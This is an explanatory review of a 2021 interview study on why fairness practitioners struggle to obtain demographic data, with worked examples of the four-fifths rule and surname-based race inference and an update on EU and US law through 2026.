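# "What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand" (2021), an interview study of demographic data in algorithmic fairness work

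## What did the study ask, and how was it done?

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, by Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, is an interview study of people who try to find out whether automated systems treat some groups worse than others. Its four authors worked at or with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies and civil society groups. They released the paper in 2020 and presented it in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They interviewed 38 people, most of them in technology companies, about the problem of missing demographic data. Checking whether a system is fair to women, or to Black applicants, usually requires knowing which people in the data are women or Black, and companies often do not know.

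People who work on algorithmic fairness measure differences in how automated systems treat or perform for different groups, and try to reduce them. Demographic data is information about the social groups a person belongs to, such as race, sex or age. The authors told each interviewee that the term also included class, geography and even proxies. A proxy is an available piece of data that can stand in for a missing one because the two are correlated; their example was a person's likes and dislikes. Below, "practitioner" means anyone who works on fairness in an organization or who decides whether its data may be used for that work.

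### Why a fairness test needs group labels

In an invented example, a model screens 100 job applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and selects 50 from A and 30 from B. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

American employers have a rule of thumb for such ratios, known as the four-fifths rule or 80% rule. It comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under the current text (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally see evidence of "adverse impact" when the selection rate of a race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The model fails this test because Group B has 30 selections and would need 40.

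Without group labels, the company sees only that the model selected 80 of 200 applicants, or 40%. The overall rate would also be 40% if the model had picked 40 people from each group, or 80 from A and nobody from B, so the company can't use that rate to tell these cases apart.

Failing the rule is evidence of adverse impact but does not prove discrimination. With 100 people in each group, the 20-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 10 in each group and selections of 5 and 3, the ratio is still 0.6, but the gap is less than one standard error. Under the guidelines, a large difference may not count when the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, while a ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. Andrus and colleagues describe the rule loosely in a footnote, as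 a possible warning when one group's rate "is four-fifths that of another". A group fails the rule when its rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and the comparison with the highest group matters when there are three or more groups.

The rule is based on the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even without intent. The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, while noting that they remained in effect. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the rule's legal status, so a company that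 wants to compare groups for its own reasons needs the same labels.

Most fairness-testing software requires demographic data. Andrus and colleagues list six open toolkits, including Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool, and the fairness methods in all six need such data. Researchers had proposed ways around the problem. Some methods use inferred demographic data, which is a guess at a person's group from other data rather than the person's own answer. Others search computationally for badly served groups without using demographic labels. The authors wanted to know how people with a product to test dealt with missing demographic data in practice.

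### Where the question came from

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had already run into this problem in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 more people in the industry. They were studying the much broader question of what such teams need to build fairer systems, but missing demographic labels kept coming up. Most auditing methods in the research literature assume that the auditor knows each individual's group. Many interviewees had this information only at a coarser level, such as a region or a school, or not at all. A few teams had tried to audit with the coarse data but soon gave up for lack of time. One hiring team built a tool to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, then decided against using it. Of the 69% of survey respondents who were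 asked about tools for auditing without individual demographics, 70% said such tools would be at least "very" useful.

In *Awareness in Practice*, Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019) compared US civil rights law in credit, employment and healthcare. They found no consistent principle for when companies should collect data on race and sex. The law requires some companies to collect it and largely forbids others to. Technology platforms and vendors rarely had clear guidance either way, and many large technology companies did not collect or infer some of these attributes. One example shows how hard it is to study discrimination without such data. When Congress told the Federal Reserve to study credit scores and discrimination, the Fed had to build a new database for its 2007 report by joining Social Security records to a national sample of credit files. Few researchers outside government could do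 that. Bogen and her co-authors concluded that many of their field's techniques might never be used outside research.

They presented this work in Barcelona in January 2020, at the conference that later took the name FAccT. Alongside the same conference the Partnership on AI held a closed meeting on when and how organizations should collect and use demographic data to detect bias. Its partners had often complained that nobody was clear about which uses were acceptable. Andrus, Spitzer and Xiang (2020), in *Working to Address Algorithmic Bias?*, reported four points of tension from the discussion:

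- what should count as demographic data, given that the regulated categories differ between the US and the EU and that almost anything can serve as a proxy;
- how to get legal, communications and leadership teams to agree on collecting it;
- whether the measurement would itself be biased, for instance because only some people volunteer their data;
- how to make sure that an organization uses the data for the purpose it gave.

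The same post, from April 2020, invited people to take part in a new interview study.

### Who took part and what they talked about

The 38 participants came from 26 organizations, with at most five from any one. Thirty-four worked at for-profit technology companies, 55% were at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 80% worked in the United States. To qualify, a person had to have worked on detecting bias in a model or product, or know either a company's policies on using demographic data or the outside regulations on it.

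Andrus and colleagues print a code for each participant beside his or her sector, which makes it possible to count roles within sectors:

| Sector | Technical staff | Leadership | Product, program or project managers | Legal or policy | Researchers | External consultants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising technology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Finance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
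| Healthcare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Hiring and HR | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Multi-sector technology | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Social media | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Telecom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 38 |

The authors first recruited through their own professional networks and asked those contacts to pass the invitation on. They also wrote to mailing lists and looked up the people behind news stories and company publications on bias. To reach strangers, they used LinkedIn's recruiting service, where they had to make clear that they were not offering a job. After each interview, they asked for further names. They sought participants from both heavily and lightly regulated industries, because earlier work suggested that regulation would make a difference.

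Each participant joined one video call of 60 to 75 minutes, sometimes with colleagues. The interviewers asked for stories more than opinions. They asked participants to describe a time when they had tried, successfully or not, to use demographic data to look for bias, including what data they wanted, whether they could get it, and who had to approve. Legal and policy staff got a version of the same questions, about how they judged requests for data. Broader questions came later in the call, such as how to weigh users' privacy against the need for the data, or what bias assessment would look like in an ideal world.

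The team transcribed the recordings, deleted the audio and removed identifying details. They began the analysis with open coding, which means making up short labels for passages while reading, without a fixed list. They did this for a quarter of the interviews and grouped the labels into themes around the challenges and constraints in using demographic data. They then drew up a list of codes from the themes and applied it to all the transcripts, adding codes as they went. The method suits a subject without an agreed list of obstacles. It also means that the themes were about difficulties from the start, so they would include little about a company where everything went smoothly.

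### What data they had

Almost every participant described access to demographic data as a significant barrier to fairness work, though the barrier was much higher for some attributes than for others. Nearly all the companies that collected or commissioned their own data had information on age and sex (which participants mostly called gender), and they often used it to look for bias. Participants considered both attributes less sensitive than other categories.

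Few practitioners had direct access to data on race outside employment, healthcare and occasionally financial services, so most did not try to test their products for racial bias. Those who did generally used proxies or inferred values, and these methods rarely came into regular use. Participants nevertheless saw race as important in every sector. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said one participant from social media. The difference in access between race and sex or age partly follows the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which includes race in the "special category data" it protects most strictly, but not sex or age.

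Outside consultants and companies that sell software to other businesses were in the worst position. They generally had very little sensitive data of any kind, because the people involved were their clients' customers or employees. This is awkward because outside auditors are often the people one would most want to have the data.

### How far the evidence reaches

An interview study like this one can show what kinds of obstacle exist, but not how often each occurs. One credible account of a legal team turning down a request for data is enough to show that such refusals happen, and 38 long interviews across eight sector groups will turn up most of the common kinds of obstacle. Andrus and colleagues mostly report their themes with words like "many" and "several" instead of counts, but counts would not have helped much. Even in a random sample of 38, a finding of 50% would have a margin of error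 of about 16 percentage points, and this sample was not random. Some sectors had very few participants, such as four in finance and two in advertising technology. An earlier study by Holstein and colleagues added a survey to see how widespread its interview themes were, which Andrus and colleagues did not do.

The headline finding about "almost every participant" may not hold for the industry as a whole, because recruitment favored people who had struggled to get demographic data. Andrus and colleagues' public invitation described the project as exploring demographic data "as a barrier to detecting bias", which gave people who had hit that barrier more reason to sign up than people with all the data they needed. Recruiting through the researchers' own contacts, and then through the contacts of those contacts, favored the same people, although the LinkedIn searches will have reduced this bias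 somewhat. Companies where nobody works on fairness are probably missing too, and nobody there would have noticed a lack of labels. Holstein and colleagues recruited in much the same way and admitted that their interviewees might be unusually motivated. They also recognized that such a sample shows the barriers that stop people who are actually trying to work on fairness, and that seems the right way to read the 2021 paper as well.

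The study relies on participants' own accounts, and the authors did not inspect databases, internal policies or refused requests. An engineer who hears from the legal department that the company cannot collect race may not know whether the law forbids it or the lawyers would just rather not, and the difference matters a great deal for any remedy. The table shows that all four legal and policy participants worked in advertising technology or social media. For finance, healthcare and hiring, where the rules are most definite, the account of the law comes from managers, technical staff and one consultant. Some participants also spoke with colleagues on the same call, which may have made them more guarded about their employer.

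Four in five participants worked in the US, so the study is a better guide to how American offices deal with European privacy law than to how European companies do. The authors interviewed only practitioners, so their findings about data subjects, the people the data is about, are practitioners' beliefs about what those people would accept or resent.

The Partnership on AI paid for the research. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* lists Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft as the source of its original multi-year grants. Foundations pay for part of its work, and every for-profit partner makes an annual contribution. The organization classifies its primary corporate funding as charitable gifts with no strings attached, although Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* also calls the partners' payments membership dues. Companies and nonprofits have equal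 numbers of seats on the board, and directors have no say over the results of individual projects. These are reasonable protections against a sponsor rewriting a paper, but they do less to prevent a reluctance to offend members, who belong to the industry under study. Participants complained at length about their own companies' priorities, and the authors declined to recommend simply collecting more data, whereas one would expect a paper biased by that reluctance to blame privacy law and ask for looser rules.

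## Which laws and company pressures kept the data out of reach?

Participants said that privacy law, discrimination law and their own employers kept demographic data out of reach. They described few outright bans. More often, the law allowed some access to the data, but someone on a legal, policy or leadership team decided against it.

### Privacy law

Most participants worked in the United States, yet the GDPR shaped how their legal and privacy teams handled requests for data. The GDPR bars companies from processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Few participants thought this made fairness testing impossible, and the UK's privacy regulator had published guidance under which companies could collect sensitive attributes to detect bias. But companies generally avoided the risk by not collecting such data on a large scale.

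Removing names from the data did not help much. A legal specialist in advertising technology explained that the older approach to privacy covered data with a name or email address attached, while GDPR-style rules also cover a record whose only identifier is a code for someone's browser.

Some companies did get data on race. They used government datasets or public ones in which people had reported their own race, or they followed a regulation that explicitly applied to them. A few collected it for user studies, with informed consent, payment and strict legal review. Outside the US, Andrus and colleagues found attempts to collect it only in hiring, where national versions of the GDPR tend to defer to employment law.

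Many requests failed because of another GDPR principle, that a company should collect only the data it needs. Fairness teams struggle to meet that standard because they can't show that they need data on race until they have found a racial disparity, which they can't do without the data. A technical employee at a social media company described long conversations with policy and legal staff, and then with outside groups, about whether the need to measure outweighed users' privacy concerns. A manager at another technology company blamed both the GDPR and the "ethos of tech fear and nervousness and lack of trust" around it.

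Legal teams also discouraged companies from using data they already held to guess users' demographic groups without asking them. The GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people request the data a company holds about them, and a policy specialist said it was still an open question whether this included inferences. If it did, a company that had guessed a user's race might have to show the user that guess.

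Privacy rules also kept data from outside auditors, consultants and software vendors. Some auditors got access to pseudonymized records, in which codes replace names, but many had to build models or give advice without seeing the data. Some of them used a public dataset from a similar field, along with access to the client's system or knowledge of how it worked, to point out likely failures.

One practitioner used no data and worked with the client's employees and subject experts to draw up structural causal models, which set out what influences what. For example, if race affects where people live and a lender's model uses their address, race could affect the lender's decisions. A client can learn from this where to look for discrimination, but without data nobody can tell whether there is any, or how much.

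### Discrimination law

US law requires mortgage lenders to collect applicants' demographic data and nearly bars other lenders from doing so. Regulators hold both to anti-discrimination standards, so a credit card company has to avoid discriminating by race without asking anyone's race. The finance participants' employers estimated race from surname and address using a method called BISG, following the example of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending.

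The people who built the models saw neither the real data nor the estimates. A separate compliance team tested each finished model and sent it back if it found discrimination. "They kind of want the whole testing function to be a black box," said a technical employee in finance, partly so that nobody could design a model to get around the test. That is a sensible precaution, but it kept engineers from seeing how their models affected different groups. A legal duty did not guarantee a test either. According to a senior finance participant, regulators did not enforce the ban on discrimination by sexuality because they knew how hard it was to get the data.

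Demographic data was easier to get for hiring companies. Large US employers report the sex and race of their workforce on a federal form called the EEO-1, and practitioners could often get data in the same categories to check their models against the four-fifths rule. Teams that corrected biased models relied on specially collected datasets, mostly from clients. They generally used these only before release because of practical and legal limits on feeding demographic data into a live system. Clients could also be an obstacle, and one manager recalled some in another country who said that demographics were not important to them.

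Healthcare companies often held the data already because they needed it for treatment. One organization also tried to follow the Institute of Medicine's six dimensions of healthcare quality, which include equity. Healthcare participants saw their job more broadly than other participants did. If a model showed that one group was getting worse care, they might intervene at any point in treatment, whether or not the model had caused the difference.

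In other sectors, participants were unsure what discrimination law required, and their companies did little in response. A company that tests for bias and finds some then has a record showing that it knew. If it does nothing, because nobody knows how to fix the problem or because management has other priorities, that record could help someone sue. One manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of early testing against the risk that the results would leak or turn up in litigation. Even lenders, which are more closely regulated, had this worry, according to Government Accountability Office testimony to Congress that Andrus and colleagues cite. Participants thought it was often easier not to collect the data, unless a company was marketing itself as fair or responding to outside pressure.

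### Inside the company

Fairness teams also had to persuade colleagues outside legal roles. Several participants had to justify their analyses by expected gains in key performance indicators, the numbers a company uses to judge its products and teams. Fairness work often didn't affect those numbers, so practitioners argued instead that it would help the company serve some groups better. If that argument failed, the company might drop the work. Better data could also be too expensive or take too long to gather. Other teams had established procedures for handling data, and it was hard to know how much a fairness team could change them.

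Companies also worried about bad publicity. A manager at a large technology company imagined how users would react if a firm with a poor record on privacy began asking about their race, and concluded that "we can't even ask that."

The same worry could also lead a company to collect data. A consultant said that once the public had noticed bias in a service, pointing to legal compliance no longer satisfied anyone and the company had to act. Participants reported that their companies then began limited data collection to address the complaint. Presumably the privacy laws had not changed, so these companies' earlier refusal must have been partly a choice. Collecting data in response to public complaints also makes companies more likely to measure the biases that journalists and campaigners have already found.

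### What European law now permits

European law has since dealt with part of the privacy problem. An exception in the EU's 2024 AI Act, Article 10(5), let the providers of high-risk AI systems, who develop them and put them on the market, use special category data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a.

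Paragraph 1 of Article 4a keeps the exception for providers of high-risk systems. Paragraph 2 extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may use it only for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet the same conditions:

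- the processing is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias;
- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively;
- the company limits re-use of the data, pseudonymizes and secures it, and controls and documents who has access;
- no other party receives the data or gets access to it;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
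- the company's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

The GDPR's special categories cover race, ethnicity, health, genetics, religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation, sex life, and biometric data used to identify someone, according to the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company that tests for bias by either one needs only an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR.

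Companies can use Article 4a now, although the main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. According to the preamble to the European Union's regulation, this is to let providers of high-risk systems prepare. Those providers will eventually have to examine their data for bias. Paragraph 2 creates no such duty for anyone else, as its last sentence specifies.

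That sentence settles a point that two European data protection authorities raised in January, when the text was still a draft. The European Data Protection Board brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported a wider exception in principle, because uncorrected bias may pose a wider risk once a system is in use. But the European Commission's draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest, and the authorities wanted "strictly necessary" to apply to all systems. They also wanted the exception limited to sufficiently serious risks, and asked for examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using such data. They objected that "may" in paragraph 2 left it unclear whether companies would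 have a duty to test.

They got much of what they asked for. The final text requires strict necessity throughout, and the preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences, where bias could shut some groups out of public services.

With Article 4a, a fairness team like those in the study can point its lawyers to an explicit legal basis for using data on race. They may still disagree about whether the data is necessary, and the test is now stricter because the company must explain in writing why no alternative would work. Where testing is optional, a cautious lawyer can still refuse to allow the data's use without breaking the AI Act.

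The bar on access by other parties is a problem for outside auditors, who were already short of data when Andrus and colleagues interviewed them. Read literally, it stops a company that relies on Article 4a from giving individual records that include race to an auditor or to the vendor that built its system. But under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data on a company's instructions is not a "third party", and a court might decide that such contractors are not "other parties" either.

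An auditor could also send test code to the company and get back only group totals, but the auditor would have to trust the company to run the code on the right data. Because of the deletion rule, an auditor who arrives after a company has fixed a bias may be unable to check the fix against the original records. Asking people for explicit consent could also work, if enough of them agree. The bar will probably hinder independent audits until a court or regulator clarifies it.

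### What has changed in the United States

American regulators have changed discrimination law instead. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and from 1977 its implementing rules, Regulation B, recognized an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes the new lending rule as part of that effort.

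The CFPB published the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, on 22 April 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 21620), and it took effect on 21 July. Under the new wording, ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Lenders still may not use a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally favor or harm a group. The agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

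Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first on 27 May, joined by another nonprofit and two fair-lending consultancies (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Both sides will file briefs until 12 January 2027, and the blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations brought the second suit, which Rouzer (2026) announced on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

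The rule no longer recognizes the liability that gave lenders a reason to estimate race and test for bias, but it didn't make the data easier to get. The CFPB's web guide to the regulation, also titled *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, still lists limits on collecting protected information among its topics, so lenders outside the mortgage business still face restrictions like those the finance participants described. Mortgage lenders have more reason to keep testing, because in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act.

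Another part of Regulation B will require small-business lenders to collect some demographic data, with a compliance date of 1 January 2028. In May 2026, the CFPB narrowed that requirement, dropping data on pricing and the reasons for denials, as well as the finer categories of race and ethnicity. Without the reasons for denials, it will be harder to tell whether a gap between groups has an explanation other than discrimination.

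The reporting system that helped hiring companies may also end. On 21 July 2026, the day the new Regulation B took effect, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 requirement. The requirement covers companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Since 1966, they have had to report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity, with the numbers of men and women in ten broad job categories. The proposal went out for 30 days of public comment and needs the commission's final approval.

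The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Opponents replied that without them the agency would lose a critical tool for spotting patterns of discrimination. The form covers employees but not applicants, so it can't show how a hiring model treated the people it rejected, but it gave employers standard categories and a reason to ask about them. Practitioners applied the four-fifths rule to those categories, and that rule may also disappear if the EEOC carries out its plan to rescind the guidelines.

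### Less to fear, and less reason to look

Participants said companies were afraid to measure bias because the results could be used against them. Weakening disparate-impact liability should reduce that fear, but it also removes much of the benefit companies could get from measuring.

In an invented example, a lender's model has a disparity that would cost it $2 million in court. If the lender never tests, it has a 5% chance of losing such a case, for an expected cost of $100,000. A test costs $30,000. If the lender can fix what it finds, its chance of losing falls to 1%, or $20,000. If it can't, the chance rises to 15%, or $300,000, because plaintiffs can now use the test results. With p as the probability of a fix, and all amounts in thousands of dollars, testing pays when

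30 + 20p + 300(1 − p) < 100,

which means that p must be above about 0.82. A lender that is less sure than that of finding a fix does better not to look, which is the fear that participants described. If disparate-impact liability disappears, so does the danger of the $300,000 outcome, but the lender also no longer has an expected $100,000 loss to reduce. It is left with a $30,000 test that saves it nothing in court.

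Participants' accounts of their sectors suggest that losing the reason to test matters more. Companies in finance and hiring, where the duty not to discriminate was clearest, did test their models. Companies that were unsure of their duties often preferred not to check for discrimination. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had just four participants from finance and five from hiring.

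The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs allege that lenders are already cutting back. BLDS, one of the two consultancies, reported that clients had reduced their spending on its services before the rule took effect. Plaintiffs must show harm to sue, so BLDS had an incentive to stress its losses, although a fall in demand is not surprising.

The fear may not go away either. According to the plaintiffs, the CFPB holds that reducing disparate impact itself encourages disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently because of their group. If courts agreed, a lender that measured a racial gap and adjusted its model to close it could be creating evidence of disparate treatment. Andrus and colleagues had already written that companies could be sued for attempting algorithmic fairness, but participants rarely mentioned this risk.

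## Why did practitioners doubt the data they could get?

Practitioners who got permission to use demographic data often doubted its quality, because people skip questions about race and sex, and guesses at the missing answers can be wrong. They also worried about which groups to test, whether their employers would use the data only for its stated purpose, and what to do if they found bias.

### Asking people

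Interviewees' most common concern about self-reported data was that it was unreliable or incomplete. People have little reason to provide it outside government forms, so companies often have to offer an incentive. One finance participant said federal law allowed optional surveys, but very few people responded. Explaining the purpose more clearly might have raised the response rate, but better data could also have increased the institution's liability. The institution used the few answers it got only to check data from other sources.

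A low response rate distorts the data most when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and later surveys all 1,000. If 20% of the approved applicants answer but only 10% of the rejected ones do, the lender gets 60 answers from approved applicants and 70 from rejected ones. Its data then show an approval rate of 46% instead of 30%. Bogen (2024) notes in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, that some communities decline to answer, or misreport, more often than others.

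Participants mostly blamed distrust. One social media team, trying to diversify its search results, asked users whether they would share more demographic information. Users generally said no because they suspected the platform would use their answers to decide what to hide from them. A consultant doubted that any company would show millions of existing users a pop-up question about gender, but by 2024 LinkedIn, YouTube and Instagram had all tried voluntary surveys, according to Bogen. Response rates for such surveys tend to be low, and Instagram's chief executive recorded an appeal to users to take part.

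Answers can also be hard to interpret. One social media platform had four gender options: male, female, custom and unknown. Users who chose "custom" could write in their own term, but they were not necessarily non-binary. "Unknown" covered both people who had never answered and people who had declined to. If a model works badly for "unknown" users, an analyst can't tell who is affected.

Healthcare participants thought about the problem differently. "We think about data collection as data donation," said one leader, who compared it to giving blood. Andrus and colleagues thought this idea might raise response rates in other fields, but expected it to be hard to apply there. A patient can see why a doctor asks and may get better care for answering, while a social media user has much less to gain.

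### Guessing instead

Participants disagreed sharply about inferring demographic data that people hadn't disclosed. Lenders did it routinely. A leader at a hiring company, where the law already provided for collecting the data, was "deeply opposed" and wondered who would ever do it. In other fields, participants mostly made inferences about content, such as the skin tone of people in images or the gender of a text's author. One social media employee ruled out inferring race or sexual orientation without people's fully informed consent. Others thought it might be less offensive to estimate only a group total, such as the percentage of women in a dataset.

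The lenders' method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial makeup of a surname in census data and adjusts it for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the full formula, which amounts to

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to a given group. The second is the share of that whole group who live in that place. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst multiplies the two factors for each group, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

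For example, suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that 0.02% of all members of A and 0.08% of all members of B live in the person's neighborhood. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.6 × 0.0002 = 0.00012 for A and 0.4 × 0.0008 = 0.00032 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.00044, gives a probability of about 27% for A and 73% for B, so adding the address to the surname changes the guess from A to B.

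The multiplication works only if, among people of the same race, surname is statistically independent of where they live. This is not strictly true, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

On Florida voter data, BISG is wrong about 15.1% of the time, according to *STRATA* (2025), which presents a rival method. An overall figure like this hides large differences between groups. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested a version of BISG that also uses first names, on more than 38 million voters in six Southern states that record self-reported race. These are the shares it classified correctly:

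| Self-reported race | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

An audit for bias against Asian women would miss nearly half of them, partly because many women take their husband's surname, which makes the method less accurate if he is of another race. Dasanaike looked at Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. The method classified 10.9% of them correctly using their current surname and 50.6% using their earlier one.

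Name-and-place methods can also work poorly for small groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025), a study of health records, cites scores for how well these methods separate members of a group from everyone else. The scores range from 93.6 for Hispanic patients to 67.5 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, where 50 is no better than chance.

### What errors do to a measured gap

Wrong labels can make a biased system look fair. The hiring model from the earlier example selects 50 of 100 applicants from A and 30 of 100 from B, a ratio of 0.6. If an inference method mislabels a random 30% of each group, the people it labels A are 70 members of A and 30 of B, with 35 + 9 = 44 selections. The people it labels B have 21 + 15 = 36 selections. The measured ratio is then 0.82, so the model passes the four-fifths rule.

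Errors that are not random can instead make the gap look larger. Suppose the method's only errors are to label 20 members of B as A. These 20 live in wealthy neighborhoods where most people belong to A, and the model selected 12 of them. Of the 80 people still labeled B, the model selected 18, or 22.5%. Of the 120 labeled A, it selected 62, or 52%. The measured gap is 29 percentage points, when the real one is 20.

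Both kinds of distortion occur in practice. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which BISG tended to overstate racial gaps. In small-business lending, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found that BISG's errors cut the measured racial gap in approval rates by 43%, so a real gap of 10 points would be measured as 5.7. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) showed that auditors who ignore inference errors can miss real skew in who sees an online ad, especially when the sample or the skew is small. The paper also presents a correction, which requires auditors to estimate the error rates from people whose demographics they know.

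Analysts can use the probabilities without assigning labels, so the person in the BISG example counts as 0.27 of a member of A and 0.73 of a member of B. The CFPB used the probabilities directly, while Meta assigned people to a group if their probability of belonging to it passed 50%, according to Bogen. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) summarizes the known biases of both approaches. Weighting by probability understates the gap if race is still correlated with the outcome among people who share a surname and a neighborhood. A loan officer who meets applicants and treats them differently by race would produce that pattern. A cutoff can overstate or understate the gap, depending on where the analyst sets it.

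A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that if analysts assign each person to their most likely group, the estimate for a group converges to the outcome rate among people assigned to it, which may differ from the rate among its actual members.

The test closest to the participants' situation used data from the ride-hailing company Uber. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) obtained self-reported demographic information from Uber users who agreed to share it for research, then compared the racial gaps found by inference with those found from people's own answers. The inferred gaps were significantly too large or too small, as Imana and colleagues summarize the result, but inference could still be useful for telling which group was worse off. That is enough to justify a closer look but not to apply the four-fifths rule, because a modest error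 can move a ratio across the 0.8 threshold, from 0.78 to 0.82.

### When a guess is the right measurement

A guess at someone's race is sometimes more useful than their own answer. One consultant had worked on a system where users might treat each other differently because of race. Those users would react to the race they perceived, which may differ from the one the other person would report. Airbnb had a similar problem, since hosts might turn guests away because of race. An outside research partner recorded the perceived race of a subset of users, who could opt out, and Airbnb used the results to check whether hosts accepted some groups less often than others. The consultant still expected a backlash against any company that went around "guessing everybody's races".

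Other participants used proxies without inferring anyone's group, for example by comparing subscription tiers for signs of a problem related to socioeconomic status. They treated a large difference only as a reason to investigate. Andrus and colleagues worried that teams would get used to their proxies and stop thinking about how inadequate they were. That fear seems reasonable, given how widely analysts have used BISG despite its known errors.

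### Choosing the groups

Accurate answers are of limited use if the categories are wrong. A product manager in hiring complained that the government's categories dated from the 1960s and offered only six options for race and two for gender. Broad categories can hide groups that are badly served. According to Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities*, Hmong communities face extreme disenfranchisement, but people tend to assume that they have the opportunities typical of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as a whole. Letting people write in their own answers only postpones the choice of categories. For example, LinkedIn tells users that it may count "Korean" as "East Asian".

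More detailed categories leave fewer people in each group. A healthcare leader worried that patients with rare answers would become "an N of 1" that nobody could work out how to help. Combining attributes makes the groups much smaller. Andrus and colleagues point out that five attributes with four options each produce 4⁵ = 1,024 groups. If a company has 10,000 users spread evenly across them, each group has about 10 people. A measured rate of 50% then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points, so even a large difference between two groups could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 100 people in each group, or 102,400 users. Real users are not spread evenly, so even then the smallest groups would have fewer than 100 people.

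Regulators have had to deal with this too. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, and auditors are expected to test combinations of sex and race. But the law lets them leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, and Bogen warns that this may exclude many of those combinations, as well as Native and Indigenous groups.

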